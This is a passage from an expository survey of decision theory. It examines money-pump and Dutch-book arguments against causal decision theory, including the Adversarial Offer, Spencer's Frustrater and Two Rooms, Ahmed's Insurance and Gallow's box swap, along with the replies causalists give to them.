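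The seller can get around this by promising to put $5 in each box if he expects no purchase. Declining would then leave her $4 short of the best she could have done, while buying a box would still leave her only $3 short, so she buys one and loses her dollar. The promise costs him nothing because he never expects her to decline. If he is right only 75% of the time, and his mistakes are split evenly between the other two predictions, promising $4 per box is enough to make her buy, and he makes an average of 12.5 cents per sale.

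The benchmark theory that Ralph Wedgwood published compares each option with an average. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood argues that an agent should compare her options only within each state of the world, and ignore how good one state is compared with another. Schwarz gives the formula in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*: in each state, the agent subtracts the average value of all the options from the value of the act, then weights the result by the probability of the state given the act. Suppose the seller predicts perfectly. If he expected her to buy box 1, then buying box 1, buying box 2 and declining bring −$1, $2 and $0, so buying box 1 is $1.33 below average. If he expected no purchase, they bring $2, $2 and $0, so declining is also $1.33 below average. Buying and declining therefore tie, and she would buy if each box held an extra cent when he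 expected no purchase. If he makes occasional, evenly spread mistakes, buying comes out ahead without the extra cent.

The seller can exploit these theories with a single box. Suppose he offers it for $1 and puts $3 in it only if he expects the buyer to refuse. If she buys, she loses $1 that she would have kept by refusing. If she refuses, she would have done $2 better by buying. Weatherson groups the theories of Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski and Barnett together because they agree when there are only two options, and here they all favor buying. So does the rule of choosing the option with the smallest shortfall. If the seller is a perfect predictor, a buyer who follows any of them is certain to lose $1.

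Orthodox CDT does slightly better when the seller offers only one box. If the buyer is less than one-third confident that the seller expected her to refuse, she values the box at less than its price and doesn't buy it. With two boxes, she buys one whatever she believes about the seller's prediction.

Schwarz found much the same weakness in Wedgwood's theory by changing Egan's psychopath button. He raised the value of killing the psychopaths and surviving from 10 to 100, and left the value of dying at −90. Wedgwood's theory then recommends pressing the button, even though anyone who presses it is almost certainly a psychopath and will die. Schwarz doesn't think pressing is clearly wrong in the original case, but he says that if it seems wrong because death is nearly certain, a bigger prize for survivors should make no difference.

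### Leaving it to chance

Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out unpredictable chance devices in the original offer, which a causalist may think is unfair. If she chose a box by tossing a fair coin whose outcome the seller couldn't predict, the box would be full at least half the time and she would make at least 50 cents on average. But orthodox CDT never requires her to do this. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better one, so she has no reason to toss it unless she values the boxes equally. Even then, she may break the tie another way. If the seller always adds a cent to box 1, it is not clear that she will value them equally.

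Ratificationism does require using the coin, which is then the only ratifiable option. The ratificationist makes a profit but has no advantage over an evidentialist, who would use the same coin for the same reason that she would buy the merchant's coin in the Damascus case.

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty if he expects the buyer to randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that her decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if he can't predict how the coin will land. Tossing the coin is then no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who has decided to toss it expects two empty boxes and would rather buy nothing.

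They concede that this change also weakens the trap, which worked because the buyer knew that at least one box was full. If she thinks the seller probably expected her to randomize, orthodox CDT may recommend declining. Joyce's deliberator might not buy either. Suppose the seller always foresees whether she will toss the coin, but never how it will land. Her deliberation can then settle with one-third of her confidence on each box and one-third on the coin. At that point every option, including declining, has an expected value of zero for her, so she may keep her dollar, but if she buys, with or without the coin, she loses it.

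Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore describe a seller who can watch the buyer choose. If he sees her toss a coin, or detects from her brain activity that she is reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe," he empties both boxes. Otherwise he fills them according to his prediction. Randomizing now causes the boxes to be empty, so its causal expected utility is about −$1 and no causalist will do it. That leaves her with the options in the original offer, so she buys a box without randomizing and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting randomization is less realistic than predicting a choice. It is plainly easier when the buyer tosses a coin on a table, though a toss in her head might be harder to detect than a settled preference for one box.

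In another version, the seller only predicts whether she will randomize, but he raises the prize to offset her doubt that either box contains money. Suppose she is 80% sure that both boxes are empty. She then thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one is full, so the likelier of the two has at least a 10% chance. If he fills boxes with $11 instead of $3, her expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.1 × $11 − $1 = $0.10, so she buys. To make a profit, he must predict well enough that fewer than one in eleven of the boxes he sells are full. This requires a much better predictor than the original offer did.

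A ratificationist could ask for a way to randomize that hides even the fact that she is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that she might as well say that nobody can predict her. That seems fair. An agent with a private source of randomness is safe from these sellers, but a program whose code the seller can read may not have one.

### Beliefs that are not exact

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they suggest a change to the theory that would keep causal dominance. The buyer may be unable to settle on exact probabilities for what is in the boxes. She could instead use several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. If one set gives box 1 a 25% chance of being full and another gives box 2 the same chance, buying either box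 has a worst-case expected value of −25 cents. Declining is worth $0 on every set, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because on every set that is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

The buyer's two possible purchases are roughly complementary bets, since each box is full whenever the other is empty. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such bets. Anyone who maximizes expected utility with exact probabilities does so, and the seller exploits this. Seamus Bradley argued in 2012 that agents with imprecise probabilities should reject the requirement, though he had other kinds of Dutch book in mind.

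The proposal protects the buyer in other cases too. If her sets of probabilities include, for each act, the beliefs she would have on the supposition that she was doing it, then the worst-case value of an act is never higher than its evidential value. So if declining is worth nothing on every set, she will never prefer a purchase that an evidentialist expects to lose money on. She turns down the single box, and the promise of $5 doesn't tempt her. She also pays for the merchant's coin in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, since each city has a worst-case value of 0.1 and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee.

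It is less clear why her beliefs should be imprecise in this way. A buyer who has deliberated until she is evenly torn has a natural exact probability for each box and no need to give it up. If she includes the other probabilities because she would have them after each purchase, she is using her own act as evidence about the boxes, and causalists had told her to ignore that evidence.

This caution can also make her turn down a profitable offer. Suppose a friendlier seller, equally accurate, puts $3 only in the box he expects her to buy. His buyers make 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 on average. But if she buys box 2, box 1 is probably empty, and vice versa, so each box still has a negative worst-case value and she buys neither.

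## Paying to avoid one's own later choice: the opt-out offer and the two rooms

A causalist can foresee that she will probably lose money on the Adversarial Offer, but she still buys a box when the seller offers her the two. If he approaches her a day earlier, she will pay him not to make the offer.

### The opt-out offer

Causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to compute an expected loss, so Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which the buyer loses money for certain, even though the seller is often wrong. They added a choice before the purchase rather than after it. She regrets the purchase as soon as she has paid, so she would accept a later offer to return the box for a small fee. But if she knows that this offer is coming, she may foresee that she would return the box, and then she has no reason to buy it.

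In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that if she pays him $0.20, he won't offer them. She knows all the rules and cannot commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. He doesn't try to predict whether she will pay to opt out.

She could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But she knows that she follows orthodox CDT and will therefore buy one of the boxes on Tuesday, though she may not know which. On Monday, she treats that purchase like any other future event and estimates, as an onlooker would, that it will lose her 25 cents on average. Opting out is five cents better, so she pays and is certain to end up 20 cents poorer.

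The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes money pumps, in which a person makes a series of trades and ends up back where she started but with less money. Some work even on people who foresee every trade. The opt-out offer works only on people with foresight, since a buyer who never thought about Tuesday would have no reason to pay on Monday.

### Why the fault lies in Tuesday's choice

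Monday's payment is the only money that changes hands, but the agent is exposed to the loss because she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that paying makes sense for anyone who expects to do that. An agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. The seller hopes that the agent will refuse to opt out, because he makes 25 cents on average from a sale and only 20 from the fee.

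A causalist may reply that people can reasonably see a choice differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, she would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards she would take both. Few decision theorists count this against CDT, since by then she can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. EDT has a similar feature when both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist would pay in advance to commit to taking one, but she takes both once she has seen what they contain, because her choice is no longer evidence about it.

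Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both excuses but argue that neither applies to the buyer. The seller has made his prediction before she makes either choice, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that changes what she can affect. She values the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it has become her present act. They concede that theorists need to do more work on what a series of choices can show about a decision theory. Anyone who sets such cases aside still has to address the argument from the one-stage offer.

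### The Frustrater

A similar argument uses the Frustrater, a predictor in Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* who resembles the one in Gallow's three-box case. The agent may take either an envelope that holds $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. The Frustrater is reliable and has divided the $100 according to his prediction.

| | He expected box A | He expected box B | He expected the envelope |
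|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the causal expected utilities of the two boxes add up to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, so CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box usually find it empty. Spencer and Wells think rationality requires taking the envelope. They assume that the agent can't randomize, or that the Frustrater can tell when she does and punishes her.

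Spencer and Wells accept the opportunity defense in Newcomb's problem, but the causal decision theorist can't use it here, because everyone who meets the Frustrater chooses in a room that holds $140.

They also give a version without a predictor. A commuter can go home by ferry or by one of two highways. She knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is much slower, but not which is which. She thinks that other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one.

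### Two Rooms

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer adds an earlier choice in which the agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater and would get $40 if she took the envelope.

A causalist knows that she wouldn't take the envelope. If she thinks the Frustrater is almost never wrong, she expects to pick an empty box, and Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her. Spencer also gives a less extreme calculation. Suppose she is 40% confident that box A holds the whole $100, 40% confident that box B does, and 20% confident that each holds $50. She also thinks that if one box holds everything, there is only a 20% chance that she will pick it. Room 2 is then worth

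0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

and she takes the $35. She has used the link between her choice and the prediction to value the room, although she would ignore it when choosing between the boxes inside.

She can easily be made to pay for this. Suppose she already holds the $40 envelope and can exchange it for one of the boxes tomorrow. With the same beliefs, she would pay up to $14 today to remove that option, even though she could keep her $40 by not using it.

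Spencer's objection to her choice of room relies on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows that one of her options would yield that amount, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. She would rather be in a room where she can only get $40 than in one where she can only get $35. Adding options to the first room can't make it worse for someone who chooses well, so she should still prefer it. The principle is close to causal dominance, and Spencer doesn't expect causalists to reject it.

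Spencer thinks a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own dispositions, but someone who expects to choose badly might. A person with a lesion that made her pick the worst available option, for example, would be right to avoid a room with a terrible option in it. For the same reason, Spencer does not fault the causalist for entering Room 1, given what she would do in Room 2. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2.

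Spencer thinks losing money over a series of choices isn't always irrational, since an agent's earlier and later selves may each choose well and still do badly together. But he argues that this can't excuse the causalist's choice of room. If both selves think the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, then both consider entering Room 2 and taking a box to be worth $50, and entering and taking the envelope to be worth $40. Both selves therefore prefer every plan for Room 2 to taking the $35.

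Spencer and Wells mention another version of the Frustrater's game, in which the agent must take the envelope or give it up before choosing between the boxes. CDT now recommends the envelope, because the agent foresees that she would pick an empty box if she gave it up. Spencer and Wells regard this as a different decision problem, so it doesn't save CDT in the original one. But it shows how much a causalist's winnings can depend on whether she makes a choice in one step or two.

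### Staying undecided

Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, allows a sure loss in the opt-out case. He thinks the buyer should remain undecided on Tuesday, as in the one-stage offer. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer expects a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. The same reply works for Two Rooms. If the Frustrater can't foresee which box an undecided agent will take, the agent averages $50 in Room 2 and should enter it.

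If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice on Tuesday, the norms of rationality may not determine what she should do that day. Schwarz accepts that she should then pay on Monday to opt out if she thinks for some reason that she will buy a box, but he sees the payment as protection against a foolish choice that CDT never endorsed.

This means that CDT doesn't recommend the loss, but the buyer can still lose money. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's figures, paying the $0.20 is better whenever she thinks she is more than 80% likely to buy a box. If CDT makes no recommendation for Tuesday, she can only predict her choice from her habits, and a seller who knows those habits can use them to decide whether to approach her. A buyer who was sure that she would buy nothing would keep her 20 cents, but CDT gives her no reason to buy nothing.

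### Risk aversion

Solomon argues that people favor the envelope because they dislike risk, and that CDT can accommodate this. He uses a formula by the philosopher Lara Buchak. List an act's possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The act's value is then

R(a) = x₁ + Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) · r(P(at least xⱼ))

The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability that she will do at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

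Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, and 25% confident for each box. Box A has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25. Box B has the same value, and the envelope is worth $40. Solomon concludes that a risk-averse causalist can take the envelope. She would then expect $40 in Room 2 and go in, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

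Solomon admits that the agent won't always take the envelope. Deciding on it makes her confident that the Frustrater expected it, and if she is confident enough of that, a box looks better. If the Frustrater is 90% accurate and his mistakes are evenly spread, each box is worth $45.25 to her once she has decided on the envelope. Solomon calculates that if she keeps deliberating, she will settle at about an 85% chance of taking the envelope and a 7% chance of taking each box.

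Those figures undermine his answer to Two Rooms. An agent who expects to settle there has about an 87% chance of getting at least $40. By the same formula, Room 2 is worth about $40 × 0.87², or $30, so she takes the $35 after all.

Risk aversion can also make the opt-out offer more expensive. Suppose the buyer weights a possible gain by the square of its probability, and the seller is right 80% of the time and puts $4.50 in each box he expects her to leave. On Tuesday she is at least 50% confident that one of the boxes is full, so she values that box at −1 + 4.50 × 0.5² = $0.125 or more, and she buys it. The seller makes an average of 10 cents. On Monday she knows that whichever box she buys will have only a 20% chance of being full, so she values Tuesday's purchase at −1 + 4.50 × 0.2² = −$0.82 and would pay 80 cents to avoid an average loss of 10 cents.

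Some causalists think it is irrational to be risk-averse about value itself, rather than money. Solomon says they can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a mistake. He concedes that they can't dismiss Two Rooms in the same way, because risk aversion does not obviously explain why entering Room 1 seems wrong. He suggests that they might instead adopt a version of CDT based on plans, or treat the case like older ones in which CDT's choices over time are inconsistent.

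### Evidence too thin for a number

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, defends CDT by denying that the agent should have exact probabilities for what is in the boxes. He borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon in which a box holds many colored balls, exactly three of them blue, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If a drawn ball is blue, the chance that it has a red spot is one third. Without knowing the color, nobody has grounds for any particular probability. Similarly, the agent may learn from the Frustrater's record how likely box A is to be empty if she takes it, but not how likely it is to be empty overall.

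CDT needs the overall probability, so Borchert concludes that the calculation against the envelope can't be carried out. He thinks the point also applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's case. This point gives causalists a better reason for inexact beliefs than a wish to avoid losses. But without exact probabilities, CDT does not recommend the envelope either, and Borchert accepts that it would not by itself recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Causalists would have to derive two-boxing from dominance and add another rule to recommend the envelope, such as judging each act by the least favorable probabilities.

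### Amended theories

Other theorists have tried to keep two-boxing and still recommend the envelope. Gallow's rule does this in the original Frustrater. With a perfect predictor, someone who takes a box does $40 worse than she would have done with the envelope, while someone who takes the envelope does only $10 worse than she would have done with a box. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer double the money in the boxes to $200. Someone who takes the envelope now does $60 worse than she would have done with a box, so Gallow's rule recommends a box, even though the box she takes is still certain to be empty.

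They then let the agent choose between a $40 envelope and a room where she faces the doubled Frustrater. Although the same $40 is available inside, on Gallow's theory entering the room is bad news compared with taking the envelope outside if she might take a box there. Under some further assumptions about her beliefs, she prefers to stay out, as the causalist does in Two Rooms.

Spencer had developed a theory to secure both verdicts, but it does no better in another of their cases. The agent may take the envelope for free, pay $20 for it, or take one of the doubled Frustrater's boxes. If a second predictor expected her to pay, he has added $40 to the envelope and to each box. A two-boxer should refuse to pay for an envelope she can have for free, and someone who distrusts the Frustrater should not take a box. It seems that anyone who accepts both verdicts should take the envelope for free.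 Gallow's theory instead recommends taking a box, and Spencer's recommends paying the $20.

### Treating whole plans as options

The causalist has a problem in Two Rooms because she values the boxes differently once she is inside. She could avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start. She would have four options: take the $35, or enter Room 2 and take box A, box B or the envelope. One of the boxes is worth at least $50 to her, so she would prefer Room 2.

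Spencer rejects this solution because he thinks there are no such options. An agent at the doors can decide which room to enter, but she can't yet decide what to take inside. Even if she could, the solution would do her little good, because she would enter Room 2 to take a box, and if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, she would usually leave with nothing instead of $35.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, develops a version of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way. He shows that it respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem but not in every problem, so valuing acts this way is not enough to make causalists satisfy the principle in general.

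Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove a result that helps explain why planning ahead changes so little. In their model, a causal agent gets the same values whether she evaluates all her remaining acts together or by intervening on each in turn. Intervening on later acts gives her no extra evidence about the world, including any prediction that someone has already made.

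### Following the plan one would have chosen

Edward McClennen, a philosopher who studied choice over time, distinguished sophisticated choosers, who foresee what they will want later and work around it, from resolute choosers, who make a plan and stick to it. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he describes an entrepreneur, much like the seller who calls on Monday, who charges sophisticated choosers a modest fee for a service they could perform for themselves. They accept even though they would do better without him however things turn out.

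Critics of resolute choice reply that people can't carry out the resolutions they make, because when the time comes they will choose as if facing the decision for the first time. On this view, the buyer could never have followed a plan to refuse both offers, so that plan can't show that paying was a mistake.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider building resoluteness into the theory. Under policy-CDT, the buyer should follow on Tuesday the policy she would have bound herself to on Monday, even though she couldn't bind herself. Her four policies are to opt out, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Whatever the seller predicted, refusing everything leaves her 20 cents better off than opting out, so she doesn't pay the fee, and she avoids the Dutch book.

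But she would not have chosen the policy of refusing everything, because the seller made his prediction on Sunday, and on Monday one of the boxes already looks at least 50 cents better than refusing. A buyer whose policy is to buy that box swaps a certain loss of 20 cents for an average loss of 25. The one-stage offer has no earlier decision at which to form a better policy, and as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, policy-CDT loses money there just as orthodox CDT does.

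She would do better to ask what she would have committed to before Sunday, when a commitment could still have influenced the prediction. She would have committed to buying nothing. MacDermott and colleagues explain that to act as she would ideally have precommitted, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on what she has observed since. They call this updatelessness. An agent who reasons this way about predictors also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which causalists set out to avoid.

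Policy-CDT could instead look back only as far as the first decision in the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer object with an example. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, and thinks it unlikely that anything unusual will follow. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Committing on Thursday to take one box would have been worthwhile, so policy-CDT recommends taking one box on Saturday. If nobody had offered her the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. Similarly, if the buyer had been offered a peppermint on the Saturday before the seller's prediction, policy-CDT would recommend declining the one-stage offer.

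Keeping to a plan can also cost an agent money. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes an agent who is offered two buttons in turn and may press either, both or neither. A predictor is certain to have foreseen what she will do. If he expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If he expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only stable plan, meaning one that still looks best once she has settled on it, is to press both, which brings $10. But after she has pressed the first button, leaving the second alone is also stable and brings $12, so sticking to her plan costs her $2.

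Oesterheld and Conitzer's last objection divides the opt-out offer between two people. The buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, and the buyer decides on Tuesday whether to purchase a box. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, the wife pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer are unsure what the couple should do under policy-CDT. If a policy covers only a person's own decisions, each of them has just one decision, and the wife still pays to stop her spouse from buying a box.

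## Series of choices that lose together: the insurance bet and the box swap

The husband and wife in the last version of the opt-out offer share the same beliefs and bank account, yet they can lose money together. Some philosophers think a single agent who chooses twice is in much the same position. They argue that if her earlier and later selves each choose well, a combined loss doesn't show that either choice was irrational. This defense works much better in some cases than in others.

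### The insurance bet

Ahmed devised a game in which the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the prediction was right. Spencer gives a variation called Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box contains $10, and an opaque box contains either $50 or a bill for $50 that the agent must pay if she takes the box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put the $50 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and the bill if he expected her to take both. Before she looks inside, she must bet on whether he was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

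| | He expected one box | He expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bets he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right much more than 75% of the time, so whichever boxes she takes, she should bet that he was right. Any sensible theory recommends this, and she can foresee that she will do it. Her first choice is therefore between the first and third rows of the table. Taking both boxes will cost her $15. If q is her confidence that the opaque box contains the $50, taking it alone is worth

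75q − 125(1 − q) = 200q − 125

which is less than −15 whenever q is below 55%. If she considers the two predictions equally likely, it is worth −$25, and orthodox CDT tells her to take both boxes. She then bets that the predictor was right and loses $15 for certain. Had she taken one box and bet that he was wrong, she would have gained $25 for certain.

An evidentialist also passes up the certain gain. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she takes one box and bets that he was right, because she expects 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55 from doing so.

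### Two selves in a prisoner's dilemma

Spencer, although a critic of CDT, sees nothing irrational in the causalist's $15 loss. He treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players in a game. The table gives the causal expected utility of each pair of choices, first for the earlier self and then for the later one. The figures are for a 90% accurate predictor and an earlier self who considers the two predictions equally likely.

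| | Later self bets he was right | Later self bets he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

Both selves care only about the total winnings. They value the pairs differently because the later self knows which boxes she took, and this is evidence about the prediction.

Whatever the other self does, the earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting that the predictor was right. Yet both would prefer a gain of $25 to a loss of $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. If it is rational for each suspect to confess, it seems equally rational for each self to make the choice that leads to the loss.

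The defense works only if the two selves value the plans differently. But in Two Rooms, where a causalist takes $35 to avoid facing the Frustrater, both selves rank every plan for the Frustrater's room above the $35. Spencer thinks this makes the causalist's choice even more puzzling.

The defense fails for the opt-out offer too. If the buyer considers the seller's two boxes equally likely to be full, then on both Monday and Tuesday she values buying one at 50 cents or more, refusing everything at zero, and paying the fee at −20 cents. She carries out the plan of paying the fee even though she ranks it worst on both days.

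### Choosing the best stable option

Whether a causalist loses money in Ahmed's Insurance also depends on how she deliberates. If she decides to take one box, she becomes 90% confident that it contains the $50, and values taking it alone at $55 and taking both at −$15. If she decides to take both, her confidence falls to 10%, and she values taking one box at −$105. Each choice is therefore ratifiable. Harper's rule picks between them using her current beliefs, so if she starts out evenly divided, she takes both boxes and loses $15. Skyrms's procedure leads to the same result. Taking both boxes looks slightly better at first, so she leans toward it, which makes the bill seem more likely and taking both look even better.

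In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz proposes a way out while discussing a similar game, Ahmed's Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor expected her to press it, and gains her $1 if he didn't. She may then bet that he was right, winning 50 cents if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. She could do neither and lose nothing. But Ahmed argues that if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press, CDT tells her to press and then bet, which guarantees a loss of 50 cents.

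Leaving the button alone and betting is also stable, and an agent who decides on this expects to gain 50 cents. Schwarz defends what he calls best-equilibrium CDT. On this view, an agent should value each stable option on the supposition that she chooses it, then pick the best. An agent who follows this rule leaves the button alone, whatever she believed at the start. She also takes one box in Ahmed's Insurance and expects to gain $55.

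This rule ranks the stable options by their evidential value. A causalist can accept the rule without taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing isn't stable there. But she then needs a causal reason to care about evidential value when she compares stable options and to ignore it otherwise.

Schwarz also suggests a defense for causalists who permit any stable option. Suppose the agent is about to press the button and is confident that the predictor foresaw this. If she left it alone instead, she might still believe that he had expected her to press it. She would then refuse to bet on his accuracy and end up with nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing wouldn't be stable. Schwarz doesn't think it is obvious what she would believe. An agent who actually left the button alone would have reason to think that he had foreseen it, and would bet.

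### The box swap

In Gallow's three-box case, the agent's loss doesn't depend on which of several stable options she picks. She tells an assistant which box to fetch. A predictor has filled the boxes according to which one he expected her to end up with. He is right 80% of the time, and his mistakes are split evenly between the other two boxes.

| | He expected A | He expected B | He expected C |
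|---|---|---|---|
| She gets A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| She gets B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| She gets C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose she asks for A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and adds that she can no longer have C. Let a be her confidence that she will keep A. Her confidence that the predictor expected A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, her confidence that he expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and the remaining 10% goes to C. The causal expected utilities are

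Keeping A: −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100(0.1) = 70a − 70

Paying for B: 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100(0.1) − 60 = 70a − 60

Paying is $10 better whatever the value of a, so she pays. If she had asked for B, the assistant would have offered C for $60, and if she had asked for C, he would have offered A. Because the three cases are alike, she would pay even if she had known from the start that the offer was coming.

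The box she ends up with is empty 80% of the time, and the rest of the time it is equally likely to contain $100 or a bill for $100. The box is worth nothing on average, so her average loss is the $60 she paid. With a perfect predictor, she loses exactly $60 every time. If she had asked for B at the start and kept it, she would have had the same box and $60 more, whatever the prediction was.

The amendments to CDT that deal with instability don't help, because paying is better whether we suppose that she pays or that she doesn't. Paying is the only ratifiable act, and deliberation leads directly to it. Gallow derives the verdict from a principle he calls Minimal CDT, which requires her to take one of two options if it would have the higher causal expected utility whichever she chose. Skyrms, Arntzenius, Joyce, Wedgwood, Barnett, Podgorski and Gallow himself all accept this principle.

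A causalist will even pay to have the boxes offered in a different order. When choosing between two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose she can take A now or choose between B and C later. She knows she would choose C, so she takes A. If she can instead take B now or choose between A and C later, she knows she would choose A, so she takes B. She would therefore pay $60 to have B offered first.

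It seems inconsistent to prefer B to A when those are the only boxes, but to treat A as just as good when C is also available. Gallow answers that C isn't an irrelevant extra option, because it creates the circle of preferences. He concedes that this doesn't explain the lost $60. The opportunity defense doesn't explain it either, since someone indifferent between A and B would never pay to swap, and would break even with the same boxes.

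### A tragedy within one person

Gallow advises causalists to accept the loss as "an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons." In the usual tragedy, each herder gains by grazing one more animal on shared land, and together they ruin it. Similarly, an agent who can't bind her later self may make a series of rational choices that predictably leaves her poorer. Gallow adds that evidentialists also end up poorer than causalists in some series of choices, such as Wells's game with the light. But if causalists excuse their own losses this way, they can't use Wells's game against EDT, and they must be more careful about Dutch book arguments that involve bets at different times.

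Schwarz agrees that such tragedies can happen, but denies that this is one. He argues that herders who cared only about their community's total good would not overgraze the land, and that both of the agent's selves care only about her total winnings. This argument seems a little hasty, since the selves in Ahmed's Insurance also share a goal and still face a prisoner's dilemma. A shared goal doesn't prevent the dilemma when the later self has evidence that the earlier one lacks.

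In the box swap, however, Schwarz argues that the earlier self should already want to swap. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If he expected her to swap, the box she first asks for contains a bill for $100 and the next one is empty. If he expected her not to, the first box is empty and the next one contains $100. She can't change what he expected, and in both cases swapping leaves her $40 better off after the $60 fee. Her earlier and later selves therefore agree that she should swap, but she still loses $60.

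Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. When the assistant makes his offer, the causalist has asked for a box with a bill in it, while the evidentialist has asked for an empty one and could swap it for one with $100 inside. The predictor has given the evidentialist a better second choice. Schwarz denies that the causalist brought this on herself by asking for the wrong box, because the predictor filled the boxes before she asked.

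He admits that causalists don't have worse options at the first stage, which limits the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Everyone starts with the same three boxes, one empty, one containing $100 and one containing a bill. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that no choice open to her would have made her rich. But in the box swap with a perfect predictor, a causalist who swaps could always have asked for the box she ended up with and kept it, which would have saved her $60.

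She could protect herself if she had a random device whose results the predictor couldn't foresee. In an exchange with Gallow, Schwarz says that if she used it to choose her first box and didn't learn the result, she should not swap. All three predictions would then be equally likely, and she would have no reason to think the next box was better than her own.

### Bets before and during a decision

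In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski tried to find a more general way to take money from causalists. The first version works much like the sale of the survival ticket in Death in Damascus. Demski later revised the argument so that the first bet comes before the decision and the second comes during it. The revised version is meant to apply to any act whose causal and evidential values differ, provided the agent gives some probability to doing it.

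Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, so she is 50% confident that the opaque box contains the million. Taking only the opaque box has a causal value of $500,000 and an evidential value of $990,000. Before she chooses, a bookmaker offers her a certificate for $2. If she takes only the opaque box, the certificate pays her $500,000 if the box is full, but she owes the bookmaker $500,000 if it is empty. If she takes both boxes, the certificate is void.

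Before the decision, she treats her future choice as evidence about what is in the box. She therefore expects the certificate to bring her

0.5 × ($990,000 − $500,000) = $245,000

and she buys it. As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $1. If she takes both boxes, the certificate is worthless and she may as well sell. If she takes only the opaque box, she now values the certificate causally, at 0.5 × $500,000 − 0.5 × $500,000 = 0, so she sells it in that case too. She has lost $1 for certain.

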